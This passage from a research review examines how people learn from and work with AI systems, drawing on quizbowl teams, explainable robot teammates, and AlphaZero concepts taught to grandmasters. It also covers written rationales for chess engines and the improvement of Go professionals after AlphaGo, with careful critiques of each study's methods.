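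Players also rarely mentioned an agent's record when they explained their choices. An expert coded the reasons teams gave in the recordings when they revised an answer. Agreement between AI teammates accounted for 54.8% of decisions, the players' own knowledge of the subject for 35.0%, explanations for 4.4%, and an agent's reputation for 2.0%. Players may have used what they remembered about the agents without saying so, but most of their skill seems to have come from judging the answers rather than knowing the agents.

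Agreement from an AI teammate could also mislead the humans. When the humans were wrong and one AI teammate repeated their mistake, they failed to adopt the other AI teammate's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Humans and AI agents can make the same mistake for the same reason, such as a clue that points to a more famous person, so their agreement is sometimes weak evidence that an answer is correct.

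Gor and colleagues found that people gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of cases, and failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9%. According to Maryland Today's *Humans and AI Join Forces*, the researchers had expected more overreliance and were surprised by how often skilled players trusted their own knowledge and were right. Accounts of the research for a wider public have emphasised people who give in to a confident machine, which Jordan Boyd-Graber calls the worst case in Carroll's *Can AI and People Play Nice?* (2026), a feature in a University of Maryland magazine. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* describes this happening to teams that had been discussing Luxembourg City, the correct answer, until their AI teammates suggested Bonn and Brussels.

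These players were experts who had to decide before they saw the AI's answer. Participants in the loan study by Gaole He and colleagues also decided first, but they had no comparable expertise, and the study found far more overreliance.

The tournament returned on 27 and 28 June 2026, with clues that could include photographs, maps and diagrams (TRAILS, *QANTA 2026*). The results published so far seem to cover the contest between AI systems rather than the human teams. One entry shows how a designer can improve teamwork without improving understanding. Das and Provath (2026), in *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning*, report the highest overall score. They designed their bonus agent partly so that the human captain would accept its recommendations more often. During development, they found that long explanations and hedged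 answers made people less willing to use its suggestions, so they kept the explanations short.

Short explanations are probably sensible when a team is in a hurry. But higher adoption helps only if people accept more right answers without also accepting more wrong ones. In the 2025 games, coherent reasoning and a good grasp of the question in an explanation best predicted a correct answer, but people's choices depended more on superficial features, such as whether the explanation contained a quotation. Rewarding an agent for adoption may therefore lead it to quote more without improving its reasoning.

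### A teammate that displays its rules

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, measured understanding, team speed and liking with the same AI partner. Each participant worked with a virtual robot to build a house in the video game Minecraft. The robot collected materials and crafted parts, but only the participant could build. The two could not chat, but the participant could see the robot's view of the world on her screen.

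The robot followed small decision trees, each with only four possible outcomes. One tree inferred what the human was doing, and another used that inference to choose the robot's next action. The second tree changed as work on the house progressed, so a player who had worked out the rule for one stage might have to learn another for the next.

In one condition, people saw no explanation. In another, they saw a short phrase giving the current output of the trees. In a third, they saw the trees themselves, with the active path highlighted. The robot used these trees to choose its actions, so the display showed exactly how it chose them. People saw the display while the robot was acting rather than afterwards.

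Paleja and colleagues tested understanding in 48 people who watched recorded or live play without taking part. Every two minutes, the display went blank and the viewers answered multiple-choice questions about what was happening, how the robot made decisions and what it would do next. A separate group of 30 people built the house with the robot, once in each condition. The researchers timed them and asked them to rate the robot, but did not test their understanding. The table compares each kind of explanation with none.

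| Outcome | Short phrase | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers' knowledge of how the robot decides | Better | Better |
| Viewers' predictions of what it will do | No significant gain | Better |
| Speed of less skilled players | Faster | No significant gain |
| Speed of more skilled players | Slower (both displays combined) | Slower (both displays combined) |
| Players' ratings of the robot | Closer to them | Closer, more intelligent and a better teammate |

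Decision trees were the best choice for everyone by ratings, but by building time, novices did best with the short phrase and experts did best with no explanation. Only the test showed that the trees helped people predict the robot, and only the people who watched took it.

The skilled players may have slowed down because they had to divide their attention. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already guess roughly what a helpful robot would do, so reading its rules took more time than it saved. Experts were also slower when they saw both trees than when they saw only the one for the robot's actions. The researchers divided players into 17 experts and 13 novices by how fast they built a house alone. The experts' overall slowdown was only just statistically significant, so its size is uncertain. Even so, information that helps people predict a partner may not help them work with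 it. A player might know exactly when the robot will fetch stone but not need to know, because the stone will be in the shared chest when she needs it.

The experiment nearly compared joint work with explanation. If the players had taken the viewers' test after working without any explanation, the researchers could have checked whether 10 minutes of building taught as much as 10 minutes of watching with the trees on display. They would also have needed to tell players that the robot was the same each time. Players believed they had three different partners, so they had little reason to carry over what they had learned from one to the next.

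In a later study, *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming* (2024), Paleja, Munje and colleagues let people change their AI teammate's rules as well as read them. Fifty people played Overcooked, a game in which partners prepare meals together. Teams improved more when people could modify an interpretable partner between rounds than when they could only inspect it. However, partners whose workings people could not see performed better overall, and a simple hand-written rule for cooperating did better than any of the trained partners. The improvement also came partly from people repairing the partner, and a person can fix one annoying behavior through trial and error without being able to predict much else the partner will do.

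### Practice compared with explanation

The clearest comparison between learning from a system's behaviour and learning from its explanations comes from an experiment in which people and the AI did not work as a team. In *Do Explanations Make VQA Models More Predictable to a Human?* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues asked people to predict what a program would answer to questions about pictures, or whether it would answer correctly. People improved with practice when they saw the program's actual answer after each prediction, but explanations such as heatmaps did not improve their predictions.

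This was a real test of understanding, and the people who practised had no information about the program's workings. The result suggests that people can learn more from seeing where their expectations fail than from seeing which parts of a picture mattered. It is not evidence that working together teaches people more, because the people and the program had no shared goal. The practice also closely resembled the test. Someone who has spent an hour predicting answers about pictures has trained for that task, whereas someone shown a heatmap still has to work out what it implies for the next picture. A written list of the program's typical mistakes would have been a stronger alternative to compare with practice.

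People seldom make explicit predictions in ordinary teamwork. A quiz player who sees that her AI teammate was wrong may not learn what kind of question it tends to get wrong if she had no expectation beforehand. Asking her to guess the AI's answer before she sees it would give her the kind of practice that worked in the study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, but it would also slow the game down.

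Human teams sometimes train by exchanging roles, which can give people a different view of a partner's job. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) tried this with a robot and 36 people in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*. The task was to place screws and drill them in. One group repeatedly switched roles with the robot during virtual training, while the other trained it by rewarding good actions and penalising bad ones. When people later worked with the robot, those who had switched roles spent more time working simultaneously with it and less time waiting. They also trusted it more.

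Switching roles could plausibly improve a person's mental model of the robot. Someone who has to drill in the order the screws appear soon discovers which orders are awkward for whoever holds the drill. But the robot was learning too. While the person did its job, it could observe how she wanted the job done and adjust its plan. If the team then worked more smoothly, she might have learned to predict the robot, the robot might have learned to do what she already expected, or both. The researchers could have tested how much she had learned by pairing her afterwards with a robot that had kept its original plan and asking her what it would do next.

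## Chess experiments on learning from a stronger system

The best chess engines find moves that even grandmasters may not consider. Learning how an engine chooses its moves may therefore make someone a better player. Researchers have tried to pass knowledge from strong game-playing programs to people through selected examples and through written explanations, and people's results improved in both cases. Hamade and colleagues put strong engines on a team with weaker players, but those players were also programs, not people.

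### Extracting ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores the promising continuations before the program moves. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that they could read many familiar human chess ideas from the network's internal numbers, although the network had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; preprint 2023) looked for ideas in the network that people do not have, and tested whether people could learn them.

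Each layer of the network turns a chess position into a list of numbers, up to 16,384 in the two layers the researchers searched. The researchers represent a concept as a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

To find a concept, the researchers took a position and compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line that its search had also considered. They then looked for the smallest set of weights that favours the preferred line throughout:

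minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + …, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here v is the list of weights, and z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's numbers at step t of the preferred line and the worse line. Suppose the network had only three numbers, which at one step were (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (4, 3, 1) in the worse one. The weights (0, 1, 0) would give scores of 5 and 3, so the second number might represent something AlphaZero was trying to increase, such as the activity of its pieces. Weights of zero would also satisfy the inequality, so a useful concept must separate the two lines as well. Keeping the weights small sets most of them to zero, which removes irrelevant numbers. Comparing the preferred line with several worse ones that branch off at different moves makes it less likely that the weights fit by accident. Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece,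 and for those the researchers reversed the inequality.

This method doesn't require anyone to name the concept in advance, so it can find ideas that players have no word for. But nobody knows at first what a set of weights represents, so the researchers searched for other positions in which the same weights favoured AlphaZero's preferred line, and used these as examples of the concept.

### Choosing which ideas to teach

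Schut and colleagues began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. With a gap of that size, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one, so the last part of its training had made a difference in these positions. Most of the concepts found this way would have made poor lessons, because they applied to only one position or were already familiar to human players.

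They then checked whether another program could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it to copy the final version's choices in some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained this way improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of the concept's positions, they reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

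To check whether the remaining concepts were new to people, the researchers tried to reconstruct each list of weights from patterns in the network's numbers, first using grandmasters' games and then AlphaZero's own. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the closer reconstruction no matter how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of those concepts. Of every 10,000 candidates, about 240 would pass the first filter and 175 would pass both.

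The evidence that these ideas are new to people is indirect. In a sample of 17,184 positions, AlphaZero's games produced about 5% more independent patterns than grandmasters' games in one of the two layers and about 3% more in the other. Some of the extra patterns may represent positions that people rarely reach rather than ideas they lack. A player may also know an idea but have had no occasion to use it.

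Even so, the games of strong players gave Schut and colleagues some evidence of what their learners already knew, while Qian and Unhelkar's robot-teaching program relied only on its designers' guesses.

### Four world champions

The learners were four grandmasters, all of them current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. The experiment had three phases:

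1. The player looked for the best move in four positions per concept, which gave a starting score.
2. The player saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated.
3. The player looked for the best move in new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

The researchers never told the players which positions belonged together or what the concepts were. They randomly assigned the positions to the first and last phases, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

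| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which seems to assume 16 positions in the last phase. With 15 it is 9.)

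In one of the positions, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square from which it helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5 instead, where it attacked a knight. Black is expected to reply by pushing a pawn to h6 to drive the bishop away. The bishop then goes to e3 anyway, but the pawn on h6 weakens the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, which players value at 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. White then has the better position if the pawn is on h6, and a lost one if it is not.

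One player solved none of four positions for this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards. The researchers describe the concept as using tactical threats to improve the placement of White's pieces and limit the opponent's options, but they acknowledge that this description may be incomplete. A grandmaster called a key move in another of the concept's positions "not natural". The players could evidently learn something from examples that neither they nor the researchers could easily put into words.

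### Four players and no control group

Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, and four players are too few to support a much stronger claim. If studying the examples made no difference, and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would improve in about 6% of such experiments (1/2⁴). The first player's result is the most convincing on its own, while the other three gains could easily be luck. If the five positions the first player solved had been scattered at random over the 24, all five would have fallen in the last phase only about 2% of the time.

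The researchers also analysed the results by concept. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 positions. The reported standard error of 0.12 seems too small given these counts. Even if the two falls were of one position each and the rises were as equal as possible, the standard error would be about 0.32, making the gain 2.7 times its standard error rather than about seven. This would still be statistically significant if the concepts were independent tests, but the scores came from only four people.

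A more serious weakness is the lack of a control group that took the second test without studying the examples, or after studying different ones. By the last phase, the players had missed AlphaZero's move in three out of four positions and then seen its answers. They could have learned to distrust the natural move without learning any particular concept. The researchers raise this possibility but argue that it is less likely with top players, who routinely look for hidden ideas. That is reasonable, but one would also expect a rise like the first player's, from 0 to 5, from someone who had just realised what kind of answer the positions required. Practice with the format and differences in difficulty between the two sets of positions may also have affected the scores.

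The experiment with the student programs had a control, since some of them trained on random positions. The experiment with the grandmasters could have had one too. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so the last phase could have included positions from concepts that only the others had studied. If a player improved as much on these as on their own, the gain would come from a general change in approach.

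If the players did learn the concepts, they learned them through guided study. They had no written explanation, could not question AlphaZero, and never played with it. In effect, they had the well-informed teacher described in the theory of self-directed learning. The continuations they saw were a kind of explanation, but they were fixed. Schut and colleagues suggest adding an interactive phase in which players could try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies, much as professionals already do with engines in training. A player who preferred the bishop on e3 could then find out what was wrong with it. Comparing this phase with the fixed continuations would directly test whether questioning adds anything for experts.

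The test counted only AlphaZero's move as correct, so it measured both playing strength and the ability to predict AlphaZero, and cannot separate the two. A player would have received full credit for guessing AlphaZero's move without understanding why it was good, but none for finding an equally good alternative.

### Written reasons for an engine's moves

World champions can learn an idea from a few moves, but most players need more help. Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, gave people written reasons for Stockfish's recommendations. They used endgames, which they defined as positions with at most 12 pieces.

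Their program started from the formula Stockfish used to judge a position. The formula combined more than 100 factors, such as how many moves a player has available and whether a pawn can safely advance to the far side of the board. Because these factors vary by different amounts, the program measured how many standard deviations each one was from its average across 120 random positions. For example, if a player has 40 available moves, and the average is 30 with a standard deviation of 10, the result is (40 − 30)/10 = 1. If the factor for advancing pawns is 0.7, and the average is 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the result is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.2 = 3, so the pawn is the more important reason for the move. The program put the few factors with the greatest weight into ready-made sentences. It could also explain why a move was poor.

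Das and Chernova tested two versions of the written reasons over several days against two alternatives without written reasons. One version used only Stockfish's factors. The other added knowledge from human experts, including checkmate, which had no separate factor in the engine's formula. People who read the second version played significantly better than people in both comparison groups, judged by how often they won and how their moves ranked. The improvement remained when they played without the reasons, whereas Feng and Boyd-Graber's quizbowl study had measured performance only while the displays were on the screen.

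The version that did not rely on the engine's formula alone had the clear advantage. Stockfish finds checkmates by searching through moves, and a list of factors leaves the search out. A sentence about checkmate therefore gives a learner useful information that the formula does not contain. Das and Chernova follow other researchers in calling such sentences rationales, meaning reasons that make sense in context without literally exposing how the system works. Rationales are useful to someone who wants to play better, but they make it harder to tell how much of what she has learned is about how Stockfish decides. The study measured how well participants played and how well they felt they understood the task, so it leaves this question open.

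### Watching an expert program play

In a later experiment, *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) had everyone watch the same kind of expert and varied only the accompanying text. They used two simpler games. In Connect Four, players take turns dropping discs into columns and try to get four in a row. In Lunar Lander, the player fires small engines to land a spacecraft on a pad.

Beginners played two practice games and three scored ones. They then stepped through the moves of a well-trained program, for three games of Connect Four or one of Lunar Lander, and finally played three more scored games. The researchers did not tell them that the expert was a program, so that opinions about AI would not affect the results. For Connect Four, there were 75 people in five groups of 15. Scores changed as follows between the first three scored games and the last three:

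| Text shown with the expert's moves | Change in score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.04 |
| The move only | −0.04 |
| The move and a numerical value for every option | −0.10 |
| Reasons selected by the researchers' system | +0.22 |
| Reasons assigned by the researchers' own rules | +0.26 |

A typical reason was that column 4 "provides center dominance and creates a three-in-a-row". The researchers' system learned to match reasons like this to moves, and chose the right reason about 88% of the time. Its errors did not seem to hurt people's results much. The numerical values, which resemble the evaluations a chess engine displays, did not help.

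Playing every game against a strong program and watching three expert games did not raise the scores of people who saw no reasons. This suggests that beginners can see many good moves without working out why they are good, though the session was too short to show much about what people would learn over months of play.

However, the scoring favoured the people who read reasons, because it rewarded the same features that the reasons mentioned. A player earned 10 points for a winning move, 5 for blocking an opponent's win, and 1 each for taking the centre or making three in a row, and the researchers divided the total by the number of moves. A player who won in ten moves without any other scoring move would get 10/10 = 1.0. A player who lost after ten moves but blocked two wins, took the centre once and made one three-in-a-row would get (5 + 5 + 1 + 1)/10 = 1.2. The difference of about 0.25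 between people who saw the system's reasons and people who saw none amounts to 3 points over 12 moves, or three extra moves in the centre. The people who read reasons may well have become better players, but the share of games won would have been a fairer test.

The Lunar Lander results show that giving reasons can also fail to help. The program acts many times a second, and nearly every action slows the craft, reduces its tilt and brings it closer to the pad. People who read every reason for every action improved no more than people who read nothing (score changes of −0.04 and −0.05). Another group saw only the reasons that mattered most at that moment, and repeated actions were combined into one sentence, such as an instruction to alternate the left and right engines for the next four steps. Their scores rose by 0.16, significantly more than in the groups with full reasons or none. Selecting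 reasons or combining actions alone produced a smaller gain. This fits Miller's view that a good explanation leaves out most causes.

In both games, people in every group tended to believe they had improved, including those whose scores had fallen. The researchers attribute this to beginners' tendency to overestimate their ability.

These results are some of the best evidence that explanations can teach people a skill, but they don't show how well people understood the program. The explanations used the researchers' rules to describe what a move achieved on the board, and the program might have chosen the move through a quite different calculation. The researchers didn't ask participants to predict the program's next move, although the design would have made this easy.

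### Engines that a weaker partner can follow

In these experiments, the strong system played as it normally would, and the researchers tried to make its moves understandable. Hamade and colleagues instead changed which moves the system played, so that a weaker teammate could follow them up.

Suppose a coin toss decides who makes the team's next move, as in tag-team chess. After one move, the team would win 80% of the time if the strong engine continued, but only 50% if the weak partner did, for an average of 65%. After a quieter move, the figures are 74% and 68%, for an average of 71%. An ordinary engine chooses the first move because it evaluates moves as if it will make all the later ones itself, while an engine that allows for its partner chooses the second.

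One of the three adapted engines makes this calculation explicitly. It looks two moves ahead, considers every way the coin could fall, and uses models of the other players to predict their moves. Another is Leela, a public version of AlphaZero, trained further on team games with the weak partner. The third searches through possible continuations without using a strong engine, assuming that everyone plays like the weak partner.

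The weak partner was Maia, the program from *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. Maia learned from games between people on a public website. It predicts the move a person of a given strength will make and does not search for a better one. Hamade and colleagues mostly used the version that imitates players rated 1100, who are weaker than about 80% of the site's players.

All three adapted engines beat Leela when each side had such a partner. A team's score is its share of wins, with a draw counted as half a win. The engine that calculates the coin tosses scored about 66% in the tag-team format, but 14% in ordinary games against Leela. The engine that searches with Maia's moves scored about 60% in hand and brain, where it only names the type of piece, but 0.5% in ordinary games against Leela. The strongest engine was therefore not the best partner. But weakness alone didn't make an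 engine a good partner, because the advantage disappeared when the researchers used Maia itself in the senior role.

In the tag-team games, the adapted engine that calculates coin tosses played slightly worse moves than Leela, which left its partner with easier ones. Each of Leela's moves reduced its team's chance of winning by 1.16 percentage points on average, and each of the adapted engine's moves by 1.37. But the adapted engine's partner lost only 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner.

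The adapted engine's results reflect both how well it helped its weak partner and how well it led the opposing team's weak player into mistakes. It was better than Leela at the second skill, which Hamade and colleagues call "tricking", but only the first would matter to a team facing a single strong opponent.

It is also uncertain how well the results would apply to people. The engines were adapted to the exact program they played with, and a person's moves are harder to predict. Maia also didn't change as it played more games, whereas a person might learn to follow moves that baffled her at first, which would make a more demanding partner worthwhile, at least in the long run. Strong human players do make similar allowances for weaker partners, though. Hamade and colleagues cite the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, who has said that when he names the piece for a weaker partner, he often picks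 a worse move that suits the partner better.

### What an adapted partner hides

A player on a team with Leela would see how one of the strongest engines decides, but often couldn't follow its plans. She could follow more of the game with an engine adapted to weaker partners, but she would be watching different decisions. For example, AlphaZero's queen sacrifice works because the program can play accurately afterwards. An adapted engine might well avoid the sacrifice if a weak partner might have to make the next move, and then the player would never see the idea that most distinguishes AlphaZero's play from her own.

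The loss would also show up in a prediction test. Suppose an adapted engine and Leela choose the same move in 70% of positions, and a player has learned to predict the adapted engine perfectly. If she assumed that Leela would play the same way, she would predict only 70% of its moves correctly. She would get the other 30% wrong because the adapted engine had chosen different moves in those positions to suit her. She might also be more confident than someone who had played with Leela, because the adapted engine had seldom surprised her.

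Whether this is a problem depends on which system she needs to understand. If she will always work with the adapted engine, its policy is the one that matters, and an engine that is easy to follow may also be easy to learn about. It becomes a problem when people use an adapted system to learn about a stronger one, or assume that a system that is easy to work with will make the same decisions when it works alone.

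Explanations and selected examples simplify too. Das and Chernova's explanations left out most of Stockfish's factors, and Schut and colleagues discarded the great majority of the concepts they found, partly because another program could not learn them easily. A grandmaster who mastered every concept in the study would know only the teachable part of AlphaZero's play. But each example showed a move that AlphaZero preferred, so the player could check an idea against the real system. An adapted partner plays different moves, so a person who plays only with that partner cannot check ideas this way.

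A training program could combine the two. After a team game with an adapted engine, it could show the player the positions where Leela would have moved differently and ask her to guess Leela's move before revealing it. She would already know something about these positions from having reached them herself. She would also learn from the differences how her partner had been helping her, which would be hard to discover from the game alone.

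## What the records of chess and Go players show

Experiments on learning from AI systems usually last a few hours or days, but chess and Go players have practised with computers for years. Tournament records let researchers compare how well people played before and after they had a program to practise with. However, the records measure playing strength, and nobody tested what the players knew about the programs. Players could also use a new program however they liked, so it is often hard to tell which use helped them.

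### Estimating an effect from arrival dates

People who buy a chess computer may be keener on chess than people who don't, so a simple comparison of the two groups would mix the effect of the computer with the effect of enthusiasm. Researchers can reduce this problem when chess computers reach one region years before another for reasons unrelated to how well people there play.

Suppose the average rating in Western Europe rises from 1800 to 1850 after chess computers go on sale there. Over the same years, it rises from 1900 to 1920 in the Soviet Union, where players can't buy one. The Soviet rise is an estimate of how much Western players would have improved anyway, so the estimated effect of the computers is

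(1850 − 1800) − (1920 − 1900) = 30 points

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without computers both groups would have improved at the same rate, which nobody can observe. If computers later reach the Soviet Union, researchers can check whether Soviet players start to catch up.

*Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) analyzes more than 50,000 chess players and 1.6 million tournament games from 1970 to 2000. Commercial chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 and spread in the Soviet Union only after the Iron Curtain fell in 1989. Western players improved from 1977, and Soviet players began to catch up in 1989.

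The end of the Cold War also changed other things for Soviet players, such as how easily they could travel to tournaments abroad. Two other results make it more likely that computers caused the improvement. A design limitation made early models better opponents for people playing White, and players' results improved more with White than with Black. Easier travel should have helped with both colours. The computers also helped only players weaker than the models available at the time. The first models played at amateur level at best and later ones reached grandmaster level, so stronger players benefited later.

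### What chess computers did not teach

The computers mainly substituted for human training partners. Players with few chess events nearby gained the most, and people with access to a computer entered fewer tournaments. The gap between strong and weak players narrowed.

The computers were an imperfect substitute, though, because players with access to them became less successful at exploiting their opponents' blunders. Gaessler and Piezunka attribute this to the fact that people blunder when their concentration lapses, while machines do not tire, so players who train with machines see fewer such mistakes. Players also entered fewer tournaments, which may have contributed by giving them fewer human blunders to practise on. On either explanation, players improved at handling the situations they met in training but fell behind at exploiting blunders, which they rarely met there.

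These results are weak evidence of whether players understood the computers. A player who could predict every move her chess computer made would have gained nothing from it in a tournament, where she never faced the machine. The computers were also opponents rather than partners, and they gave no explanations. The study therefore shows that playing against a responsive program can teach a skill, but it does not compare playing with reading about the program's moves.

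### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Researchers have tried a closer comparison in Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid to surround more territory than their opponent. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Professionals could study AlphaGo's published games, but they had to guess at the reasons for its moves. In October 2017 players gained access to Leela Zero, an open-source program they could run themselves. It displayed candidate moves, an estimated probability of winning after each one, and the predicted continuation.

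Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used these two dates to ask whether people learn from seeing a program's moves or need to see what they call its reasoning. They examined 1,357,523 moves that Korean professionals made between January 2014 and March 2020. At an average of 216 moves per game, that is roughly 6,300 games. For every position, they had Leela Zero choose a move and then evaluate both its own choice and the player's:

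gap = win probability after Leela Zero's move − win probability after the player's move

If Leela Zero's move would give the player a 54% chance of winning and her own move gives her 50%, the gap is 4 percentage points, and it is zero if she plays the same move as Leela Zero. The average gap was 3.52 points and the median was 1.68, so a minority of large mistakes accounted for much of the difference between the two figures.

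| Period | What players could study | Gap in each player's first 50 moves |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 to March 2016 | Human games | Starting level |
| March 2016 to October 2017 | Human games and AlphaGo's moves | Very slightly smaller |
| October 2017 to March 2020 | Human games and Leela Zero's analysis | Much smaller |

The improvement came almost entirely in each player's first 50 moves. From the 51st to the 140th, professionals in 2020 trailed Leela Zero by about as much as those in 2015 had. Shin and colleagues suggest that mid-game positions are too complex, and vary too much between games, for players to apply what they have studied.

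Military service provided a second comparison. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29, and conscripts live mostly on their bases, where they have no powerful computers and get short leave every other month. The researchers used official records to identify players who had gone without the programs for at least six months because they were serving. After Leela Zero's release, the gap shrank for players with access to AI programs but stayed about the same for the conscripts, except in one month, when the change was statistically significant.

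Conscripts were also short of ordinary practice, because they could play in at most one tournament a month. But this was equally true before 2017, so it cannot easily explain why only the other players improved afterwards. The small number of conscripts is a more serious problem, because it makes their monthly averages less precise, and a modest improvement could have gone undetected. Shin and colleagues report that a difference-in-differences estimate confirmed their finding. The comparison supports the view that access to AI programs improved people's play, but it cannot show that the programs' analysis was the important part, because conscripts had little chance to study the programs in any way.

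The players learned from Leela Zero, which was also used to evaluate their play. It was much stronger than any professional, so its evaluations were usually right. But when two openings were equally good in practice, a player who switched to the one Leela Zero rated higher would seem to have improved. The gap therefore reflects both playing strength and the ability to reproduce a program's choices, as do the grandmasters' scores in the AlphaZero experiment.

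### Reading lines and trying moves

Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn from an AI system when they can see its reasoning. Leela Zero displayed a sparse explanation, like a chess engine's, and the calculations inside its network remained hidden. Its release also gave players a way to interact with the system. AlphaGo had left them only the positions that came up in its games, but with Leela Zero they could set up their own positions, try their own moves and see the replies, or play whole games against it. The study compares a period that had neither analysis nor interaction with one that had both, so it cannot show which of them helped.

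The writer Henrik Karlsson proposes nearly the opposite explanation. To him, Go players on internet forums seemed to pay little attention to the program's reasoning. They mostly used Lizzie, a tool that displays Leela Zero's analysis, to find the moves where their chances of winning had suddenly dropped. He suggests that open-source programs may have helped because players could see huge numbers of the program's moves and absorb the patterns. Reasoning might even have held them back, since people favour rules of thumb that are easy to explain, while the programs play better without following such rules.

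A strong amateur who replied to Karlsson objected that beginners on forums are a poor guide to how experts study, and described what an expert might do. The program recommends a move, but the player sees a reply that looks bad for her and wonders why her opponent couldn't play it. The program's continuation shows a different reply, so she enters the one she was worried about, asks for a new analysis, and discovers that it fails because of a particular stone nearby. Now she knows what to look for in other games. Miller considers this kind of "why" question typical, and no collection of AlphaGo's games could have answered it.

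The amateur also pointed out that this account is compatible with Karlsson's. A player can question the program and still learn mostly by recognising patterns, because each answer gives her another relevant example. He added that questioning the program works only for players strong enough to judge its answers.

Mass exposure should help most in the opening, where similar positions recur, but answers to questions about the opening are also more likely to be useful again. Where in the game players improved therefore doesn't settle the matter. A direct test would give one group of players a large library of games with Leela Zero's full analysis and another group the program itself, and have both study for the same number of hours.

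It is also unclear when players first had a program they could use to analyze positions. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Sukwoong Choi and colleagues studied 749,190 professional moves and also found that play improved most early in the game. But they dated the change from February 2017, when Leela, an earlier program by the developer of Leela Zero, became publicly available. If Choi and colleagues are right, players already had such a program for about eight of the 19 months in which Shin and colleagues assume they had only AlphaGo's moves.

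Leela may account for some of the very small improvement in those 19 months, in which case players learned even less from AlphaGo's moves than it seems. But players did not visibly improve much in eight months with an analysis program either. Leela was a weaker program, and players may have needed time. If new ideas take a year or more to affect tournament play, some of the gains after October 2017 could have come from studying AlphaGo.

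The form of the analysis may also affect how much people learn from it. In Lantz's *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse explains why players took so readily to KataGo, a later open-source program. Earlier programs gave only a probability of winning, while KataGo also estimates by how many points a player is ahead, which is how people judge a game. Morse says this immediately made it more useful for teaching than any earlier program.

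### New moves and copied moves

Players who memorised a program's moves would improve without understanding much about how it decides. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and three colleagues looked for evidence of more than copying in over 5.8 million professional Go moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades but rose after AlphaGo. Players also departed from earlier human games more often, and their new moves became better. Karlsson attributes about 40% of the improvement to moves that players could have memorised from an AI program, and about 60% to moves that differed from the program's choice.

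These figures make it unlikely that players were only reciting what they had memorised, but they do not measure understanding. A move counts as new if it does not appear in earlier human games, so an unfamiliar move copied from a program would count as new the first time a professional played it. A move that differs from the program's first choice may be its second, which players could also have seen on the screen.

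Average move quality rose, but the average doesn't show whether the best players, the weakest or all of them improved. Karlsson originally wrote that the weakest professionals had become better than the strongest players before AI. The writer Gwern objected that Karlsson had misread a graph. The narrow band around its line showed how precisely the researchers had estimated the average, not how much players differed from one another. Karlsson accepted the correction.

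### Playing chess in partnership with an engine

In all these records, people either studied a program or played against it. Chess players have also worked with engines, in tournaments where a person may consult one before every move and then decides what to play. The former world champion Garry Kasparov has described an online tournament of this kind, held in 2005, that two American amateurs won using three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. He attributed their success to how they managed their computers.

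A more systematic study suggests that this result was not due to chance. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared results from chess tournaments between humans, between human-engine teams, and between engines. People differed in how well they played with an engine, but this skill was unrelated, or even negatively related, to how well they played alone.

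Successful team players may have done well because they knew their engines better. A player who is not a grandmaster can still notice that an engine misjudges blocked positions and consult a second engine when one arises. But successful players may also have had faster computers, divided their time sensibly, or been more willing to accept the engine's advice. Strong players may have been too ready to overrule an engine that was stronger than they were. In the quizbowl tournaments, experts benefited from trusting their own knowledge, but their AI teammates were wrong much more often than a chess engine is.

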